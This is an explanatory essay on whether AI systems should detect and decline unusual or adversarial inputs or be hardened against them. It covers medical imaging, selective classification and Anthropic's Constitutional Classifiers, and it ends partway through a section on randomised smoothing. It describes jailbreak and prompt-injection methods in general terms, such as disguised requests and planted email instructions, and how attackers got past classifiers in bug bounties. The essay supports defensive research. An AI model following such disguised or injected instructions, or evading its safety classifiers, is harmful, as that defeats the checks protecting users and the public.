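# Detecting and Abstaining or Hardening the Model: How AI Systems Should Meet Unusual and Adversarial Inputs

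## Unusual and hostile inputs, and two ways to meet them

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it until it gives the right outputs on a set of examples, then use it on new inputs. The model works well as long as the new inputs resemble the examples, but some will not. For instance, a hospital may replace its scanner, which changes the images, or a user may word a request to get a chatbot to give instructions that its developer forbids.

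Builders can prepare for unusual and hostile inputs in two ways. They can add a component that recognises a suspect input and have the system decline to act on it, or they can change the model itself so that it acts correctly on the input. Engineers disagree about which to rely on in image recognition, chatbots, medicine, driverless cars and aviation.

### Blurred, unfamiliar and adversarial

A neural network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia may receive a film that is blurred because the patient moved during the exposure. The blur removes some information, so the input is hard, but it is still ordinary because the training data included blurred films. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, their survey of models that may decline to answer, that more training data may not help with such inputs, because no number of examples will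 separate two conditions that produce the same picture.

Now the hospital buys a scanner from another maker. The films are sharp and a radiologist can read them easily, but their contrast and texture differ from those in the training set. They are unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", inputs, meaning that they are unlike the training data but were not designed to cause harm. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one scanner maker and tested them on another's, in both directions. Performance fell substantially in one direction but rose in the other, so an unfamiliar input does not always mean a wrong answer. Blurring the familiar test films, a standard way to probe such classifiers, understated the fall; the training had already included blurred images.

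An input can be much less familiar than an X-ray from a new scanner. Staff sometimes mislabel X-rays when a patient has had several body parts imaged, so a lung classifier may receive an image of a knee. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) gave a widely used chest X-ray network thousands of images of hands, arms and other body parts. Without an added detector, the network discarded none of them. If a hospital uses the network to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a knee X-ray with a confident lung finding can delay the reading of an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung.

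An adversarial input is one that somebody has made or altered to cause a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker starts with a clear film that the network classifies correctly and works out, for each pixel, whether lightening or darkening it slightly would raise the score of the wrong diagnosis. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process. No single change is visible, but the effects on the score add up across the roughly 50,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

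Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. This was partly because the researchers enlarged the changes until every image failed, but the changes were still much smaller than the noise. Chest X-ray networks are also vulnerable to deliberate changes. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried ten attack methods on two such networks, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites evidence that some susceptibility remains even after training against such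 attacks.

The boundary between unfamiliar and adversarial inputs is not sharp. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples, along with broken sensors, among the reasons an input may differ from the training data. But an attacker responds to defenses, and will change the films when a hospital installs a detector, while films from a new scanner stay the same.

Attacks on language models are usually written in ordinary language, and two kinds recur. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer forbids, for instance by presenting a request for a dangerous recipe as part of a story. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's intent. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might forward it to a stranger instead. Usage of these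 terms varies. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists both direct and indirect prompt injection.

### Why the network answers anyway

A typical image classifier gives an image a score for each label on its list, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The list has no "cannot tell" label, so the classifier always reports the label with the highest percentage, whatever the input.

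Ordinary training does not make a model's confidence percentage low on strange inputs. It corrects the model's mistakes on the training examples, and most possible images are nowhere near any of those. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, explain that a model can assign any label to regions with few examples while barely increasing its training error. An attacker can look for such a region close to a real image.

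A network can become more confident as an input moves far from the training data, when it should become less confident. Suppose it scores an image 2 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "healthy". Softmax, the standard way to convert scores to percentages, depends only on the gap between them, and a gap of 1 gives pneumonia 73%. Most image networks are made of linear pieces, so as an input moves further out along a straight line, the scores eventually grow in proportion. If they reach 20 and 10, the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

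The theorem does not directly apply to X-rays, because pixel values are bounded and an image can only get so far from the training data. Still, it means that confidence cannot be assumed to fall with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class, which matches none of the real labels, prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

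Blurred films are the mildest case, since a model can learn in training that such images deserve less confidence. Hein and colleagues note that networks are often overconfident even there. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that language models similarly tend to attempt questions they cannot solve. Prompting alone did not make the models reliable judges of which questions those were, but further training helped. They tested open models of modest size, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

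### Detecting and declining, or hardening

The first design uses a detector, a component that flags inputs or outputs as suspect. Detectors for language models are also called filters, guardrails or safety classifiers. The simplest detector rejects any input for which the percentage the network gives its top answer falls below a threshold set by the builder. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how a higher threshold leads to more rejections, which have to be balanced against the error rate. A detector can also be a separate model that screens inputs before they reach the main model, or builders can train the main model to give rejection as one of its possible outputs.

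This line of work goes back at least to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), in which Chow asked how a machine reading worn print should balance errors against rejections. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the general relation between the two.

Hardening a model means changing the model itself, usually by training, so that it behaves correctly on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. The best-known method, adversarial training, adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. The modern literature on such attacks begins with two independent findings. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in a paper that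 came out at the end of 2013 and drew wide notice in 2014. Biggio and Roli insist that the field started earlier, because in 2004 researchers were fooling spam filters and already retraining them on simulated attacks.

Some inputs suit one design better than the other. A hardened model could correctly read both the film from the new scanner and the altered film, whose correct reading is the same as before the attack. The knee film has no correct reading on a list of lung diseases, so the best a lung classifier can do is abstain.

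Language models complicate the distinction between detection and hardening, because the correct response to a jailbreak is to decline. Both designs therefore decline, and they differ only in whether the decision comes from judging the input suspect or from the model's own handling of the request. Their responses do differ for prompt injection. If a model is asked to summarize an email that contains a planted instruction, a detector blocks the email, while a hardened model ignores the instruction and finishes the summary.

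A system can decline an input in several ways. It abstains when it gives no answer because the answer is likely to be wrong, as when the X-ray classifier returns a film unread. It refuses when it declines a request judged harmful or forbidden, which it may do even when it is able to comply. Often the input then passes to a fallback, which may be a person, another model, a simpler controller, or a stop. *Techniques for Highly Accurate Optical Recognition of Handwritten Characters* (Zheng, 2012) describes a system used in China's sixth national census, in which machines read the forms and people checked only the characters that the machines had rejected. Because a car at speed can't wait for a person to check its input, as a census form can, the quality of the fallback matters as much as the quality of the detector.

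### Keeping score

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 films through a classifier with a detector attached. The numbers are invented.

| Films | Total | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, including blurred | 900 | 840 | 15 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 21 | 14 | 45 |
| Adversarial | 20 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 864 | 36 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs it answers, here 36 of 900, or 4%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless, ordinary inputs that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. For language models, the corresponding fault is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

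These figures can mislead. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, 45 of the 100 declined films were ordinary, so they make up nearly half the radiologist's extra work. Some of the 45 may be blurred films that a careful person would also have sent back, but they still count as false alarms. Selective risk depends on the mix of inputs, which an attacker can change. If 200 adversarial films arrived instead of 20, and the system handled them in the same proportions, it would answer 990 films and get 99 wrong, raising the selective risk from 4% to 10% with no change to the system.

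Researchers therefore use separate measures for attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or target tasks in which the attacker gets the intended result. In the table, it is 7 of 20 if the attacker wants a wrong reading. Robust accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of images that the system handles correctly under *every* attack within limits the tester sets in advance, such as a maximum change to any pixel.

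In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) counts an image as correctly handled by a system that can decline only if the system labels the original correctly and, for every altered version, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Without the requirement to label the original, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Nobody can try every attack on a large network, so measured robustness usually depends on how hard the tester tried. The standard test uses an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a malware detector against the most aggressive evasion they could devise. The attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the detector's complicated, nonlinear form protected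 it. But their attack was suited to simpler, linear detectors. After Biggio and colleagues published a method that worked on nonlinear ones, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that detectors of this type were vulnerable.

### Where opinion divides

Advocates of detection argue that a system need not handle every input correctly if it can recognise those it may get wrong and hand them over. Advocates of hardening answer that the detector is usually another trained model that can also be attacked, and that declining an input leaves the task undone. Others expect each defence to fail some of the time, so they would combine the two and limit the damage a failure can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends money.

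The choice between the two approaches depends heavily on whether detecting an attack is easier than withstanding it. Tramèr reports that researchers have largely assumed it is, and disputes this. A defence that scored very well on last year's attacks may do little against an attacker who adapts to it. When nobody is attacking, abstaining depends on whether models give usable signs that an input is unfamiliar, and high confidence does not prove that an input is familiar. False alarms and refusals also cause problems, mostly for people who sent nothing unusual. The whole case for declining assumes that declining is safe, which depends on who or what takes over and how quickly.

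## The case for detecting and abstaining

A family doctor who sees an unusual rash may refer the patient to a dermatologist, and few people would call the referral a failure. Advocates of detection want AI systems to hand over inputs they may get wrong in the same way. They also argue that detection is practical against attackers, because a developer can add a detector to a finished model and improve the detector each time an attack gets through.

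### When to answer

Suppose misreading a film costs a hospital 50 units, abstaining and sending it to a radiologist costs 1, and reading it correctly costs nothing. If the classifier is right with probability p, answering costs 50 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the cost of abstaining only when p is above 0.98. The classifier should therefore abstain when p is 0.95, because answering would cost 2.5 on average, and answer when p is 0.99, because the average cost falls to 0.5.

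Engineers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject whenever its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. In the hospital, c is 1/50. With only two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a hospital should never refer if a referral costs more than half as much as an error.

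Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and a network's reported probabilities are often wrong. Suppose the network reports 99% confidence on a batch of films but gets only 90% of them right. The average loss per answer is then 5, five times the loss from abstaining, but under the rule the system still answers every time because its reported confidence is above 98%. Builders therefore have to measure how often the network is right at each level of confidence.

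The same reasoning applies to language models. Most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, which rewards guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that removes this incentive. The tester picks a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and an abstention scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

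### Trading coverage for accuracy

Often nobody can say how much harm an error or an abstention would do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. Builders can instead limit selective risk and answer as many inputs as that limit allows, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes both alternatives alongside Chow's version.

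*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off. It describes a system that can abstain as a pair of functions, one that labels the input and one that decides whether to release the label. The second is usually a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

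Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the tradeoff between coverage and error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. It could answer 96% of the test images with selective risk limited to 5%, 85% with a 2% limit, and 79% with a 1% limit. Abstaining on about a fifth of the images therefore cut the error rate to less than a sixth of its original level. ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, was harder. Coverage fell to almost 60% with a 2% limit, even though an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

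The confidence score in these experiments was the network's top percentage. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that it need not be accurate as a probability, as long as it ranks answers in roughly the right order. A score of 99% that should be 90% is still useful if the network's scores are lower on the films it gets wrong. This partly answers the complaint that networks are overconfident, at least for inputs like those the builder used to set the threshold.

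El-Yaniv and Wiener concluded that very low error rates may require more rejections than many applications can accept. A system that rejects everything makes no errors, so they asked whether a system could guarantee zero errors and still answer some inputs. They assumed that the labels are correct and that one of the classifiers the learner considers is perfect. The best strategy is then to keep every classifier that fits the training examples and answer only when all of them agree. If the number of classifiers is finite, the share of inputs answered approaches 100% as the training set grows. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, they found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject everything.

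### From a threshold to a guarantee

A builder can choose a threshold and then calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a stated level of confidence. The hospital tests the classifier on films with known diagnoses that were not in its training data. At the chosen threshold, the classifier answers 1,000 of them and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but it may be lower than the true rate by chance.

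To allow for luck, the hospital looks for the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If the true rate is b, the chance of exactly j errors in 1,000 answers is C(1000, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(1000 − j), where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to pick which j answers are wrong. Adding this up for j from 0 to 10 gives the chance of 10 errors or fewer. That chance falls to 5% when b rises to about 1.7%, a rate at which the hospital would expect 17 errors. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 1.7%.

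The upper bound depends heavily on the number of answers. One error in 100 answers is also an observed rate of 1%, but the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.7%. If a strict system answers few of the held-out films, the hospital may be unable to show that the system meets the error limit, even if it makes very few errors.

Trying several thresholds weakens the guarantee. Suppose the hospital tests ten thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage whose bound is below 2%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and the choice favours thresholds that happened to produce few errors on these films. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, so each bound may have only a 0.5% chance of being too low. Ten errors in 1,000 answers then give a bound of about 2.1% instead of 1.7%, and the threshold no longer passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the correction needed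 with a binary search, which tests only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 images.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied the method to language models. They had a model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on the assumption that widely varying answers are probably unreliable. They used half of the questions to find the loosest threshold whose upper bound on error stayed within a chosen limit, then tested it on the other half. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

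Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a 5% limit on the error rate, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, got 41% wrong, and the method found no acceptable threshold for it in any of the 100 splits. In such cases the method reports that the limit is unattainable, which is useful for a builder to learn before release.

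The mathematical guarantee does not fully cover these results. Dong and Shinnou proved it for a fixed list of thresholds with a correction for multiple tries, but their experiments scan every observed score and drop the correction, arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. For Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit, only 14 splits produced a threshold. Because most splits failed, those 14 were likely the lucky ones, and their average test error was 5.5%, above the limit.

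*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample showing that this kind of shortcut can fail. The paper studies a related method that keeps a running tally as the threshold loosens. Each correct answer improves the tally slightly, and each error worsens it much more. The tally therefore moves up and down, and a threshold that looks safe on the held-out data can exceed the promised error rate on new data. The paper's repair starts from a cautious threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of steps. This recovers some coverage, but very little when the starting threshold is only just safe.

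All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. The hospital's 1.7% applies to films from its current scanner. If the hospital buys another, it can't rely on that figure until someone repeats the test. Theorists have designed learners with guarantees that hold for arbitrary test inputs under certain conditions, but an ordinary threshold has no such guarantee.

Even a mild change in the questions can make a detector score worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge whether an open model, Qwen3-14B, had answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection correctly. On new questions from the same collection, the selector did much better than a filter based on the model's own confidence, raising the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowering the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. They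 then applied the selector without adjustment to NQ-Open, another collection of short factual questions. It still beat the confidence filter, but it scored worse than a system that always abstains, because it let through too many wrong answers given the penalty for each.

An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by choosing inputs that the builder did not test. These guarantees therefore don't hold against attackers, so advocates of detection pay people to try to break the detector and measure how long it takes.

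### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

The strongest working example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company uses detectors to screen for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on "universal" jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a forbidden field. They reasoned that a novice trying to make such a weapon needs correct help at many stages and cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

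Partial protection may help when an attacker needs answers to several questions. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a model of this kind and called it illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, which makes the defence look stronger, since a trick that works on one question will often work on the next.

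The system starts from a set of rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules list what is forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medicines. The allowed topics help keep the detector from flagging all chemistry.

A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes training questions and answers, both harmful and harmless, for every category in the rules. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless questions from human contractors and use all these examples to train two classifiers, which are also language models. One reads the user's prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the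 other estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best participant got answers to six questions across all attempts.

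But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a product. The bounty shows that a very strict detector can withstand a determined group of attackers for two months, but not that a usable one can.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against different set-ups. Against a model without safety training, 16% of the prompts succeeded. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had softened their questions to get past the filters. Still, the detectors stopped far more of these attacks than the model's own training did.

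The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless requests and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post, reports that in a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations that could be due to chance. They also increased the computing required by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues report that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so people with an ordinary interest in chemistry were the most likely to have harmless questions refused.

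In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions, in a week-long challenge with eight levels. The 339 participants who passed at least one level spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. Most of the successful methods disguised the request or the answer so that a classifier did not recognise it.

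Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed a weakness as soon as it appeared. Both points are reasonable, but participants had only a week, and a serious attacker could take much longer.

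### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for further weaknesses in the 2025 design and found two general types. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material and have the model put it together, or they could have the model write its answer in disguised terms. Both attacks work because one classifier sees only the prompt and the other sees only the answer.

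These disguises make the model's answers worse, because the model has to spend effort on the disguise. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Advocates of detection can count this as a benefit, since an attacker who gets through may receive poor instructions. Cunningham and colleagues took the variation between attacks as a warning that somebody could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

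Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it. An answer about mixing food flavourings looks innocent unless the prompt shows that the user asked the model to replace a chemical's name with "food flavouring". In tests by paid attackers, the new classifier had about half as many serious breaks per attempt as the earlier design, but it cost 50% more to run.

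To reduce computation, the team screened exchanges in stages. A lightweight detector checks every exchange and passes the suspect ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to a closer check, not a refusal.

In the final version, the low-compute detector is a linear probe. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

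The probe is harder to train because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. If two conversations start with the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, because half of the examples with that opening are labelled "harmful". The researchers changed the training so that the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it when the harm appears. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

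When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final decision uses an average of the two scores, weighted slightly toward the probe. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that a model's internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The comparison of probes and classifiers supports this only weakly, because the roughly 7,000 attacks it used were recorded and could not adapt to the probe.

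Live attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the final version. After 30 hours, they found one serious break, meaning a jailbreak that answered more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight in that much detail. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each stage of the work.

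| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version uses less than a twentieth as much compute as the earlier design. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

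The refusal rate is also low. In December 2025 the team ran the final version in "shadow" mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges would have been refused.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. Most of that drop came before the change in architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with updated thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

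The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it appears in the table. At the earlier design's rate of 13 breaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks. The chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although one skilled person may make thousands of them. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks that it had missed for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

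### The practical arguments

A developer can add a detector without retraining the model it protects. Retraining is expensive and can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, while a separate classifier does not change the answers it lets through. Sharma and colleagues also report that when they tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. The 2026 design is slightly less independent of the model it protects, because its probe reads that model's activations and developers must fit a new probe for each new model.

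A separate detector also lets the operator choose how cautious to be. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models trained to abstain with models whose answers pass through an outside confidence filter. A model trained to abstain answers a more or less fixed share of questions, while the operator can change the filter's threshold at any time. A hospital and a quiz app could therefore use the same model with different thresholds.

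To compare the systems fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the filter so that both answered the same share of questions. The best trained method, TruthRL, made fewer errors than a filter on the original model because it answered more questions correctly. With a good confidence measure, the filter was just as accurate in picking which answers to withhold. About 84% of the answers each system withheld would have been wrong. When the researchers trained a model only for accuracy and then added a filter, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than that of two other methods. This combination beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest margin. The result supports leaving the decision to abstain outside the model, but it also shows the importance of improving the model itself.

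Classifiers can also be repaired quickly. When Anthropic learns of a new type of attack or wants to cover a new danger, it can revise the written rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that they did this several times during development without collecting data by hand. Defenders still have to learn of the attack first, and an attacker who keeps a working method secret may use it for some time.

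Detectors also create a record of each attempt they block, and an attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. Anthropic suggests watching for and investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and an operator can then close their accounts. In the 2026 tests, participants made 198,000 attempts for one serious break, and nobody banned them. A real attacker would have to find the same weakness without attracting attention, or keep opening new accounts. Logging helps only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the detector out.

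The developers of these systems do not present them as complete. Sharma and colleagues expect further testing to expose more weaknesses, and they recommend additional defences for models with dangerous scientific knowledge. They note that their participants were only a sample of possible attackers, and had little reason to look for stronger attacks because they were paid as soon as they obtained half the detail an unprotected model would give. The tests also used a chatbot with a fixed list of questions, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would work in other products. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and they propose, among other next steps, training the guarded model itself to resist disguised requests.

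## The case for hardening the model

Advocates of hardening want the model to do its job even on inputs that an attacker has altered, so that a radiologist still gets a correct reading and a user still gets a summary. They also distrust designs that depend on a second trained model, because an attacker may be able to fool that model too. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls filters on inputs and outputs cumbersome and resource-intensive, and says sophisticated attackers can still get around them. The objection about resources is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic's 2026 design adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

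Hardening also changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, so people who download the model get the protection with it, whereas they could leave out a separate filter. How much this helps depends on who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider, and the person running the model has good reason to keep the protection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person running the model and can retrain it to remove the protection, although that takes more work than leaving out a filter.

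### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's errors small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the errors small even after an attacker has changed every example in the most damaging way allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

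min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change, which must come from the set S. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer part finds the weights that do best against those changes. For small colour photographs, S usually contains the changes that alter each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8.

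Nobody can try every change in S, so the researchers search for a damaging one with a method called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In one training step on CIFAR-10, the program takes a batch of photographs and adds a small random change to each. As in the attack on the X-ray, it then moves every colour value in the direction that does more damage. Here that means moving each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss. It does this seven times, returning any value that ends up more than 8 from the original to that limit. Without the random start, a value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay there. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, using their correct labels, and takes the next batch.

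The program computes each attack afresh against the current weights, so the network cannot rely on memorising a fixed set of attacks. The attack's strength also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacks that took a single large step, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no robustness to PGD.

Advocates like the formula because it specifies what the defence protects against. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, whatever its method. Mądry and colleagues complained that it was unclear what earlier defences, including several detectors, guaranteed. But their own guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change, and PGD might miss it. To see how likely that was, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, so they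 conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that uses the same kind of gradient information.

On handwritten digits, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Their CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of ordinary photographs right and 45.8% of attacked ones. The same type of network, trained normally, got 95.2% of ordinary photographs right. The researchers called the robustness "significant" but "still far from satisfactory". Network size was part of the problem, as some small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

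### Randomised smoothing

A network that withstands every attack researchers try may still fail against a new one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to prove that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, that change tends to have little effect on which label is most common.

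Suppose the network gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, and the noise has standard deviation σ. No change smaller than R can then alter the system's answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

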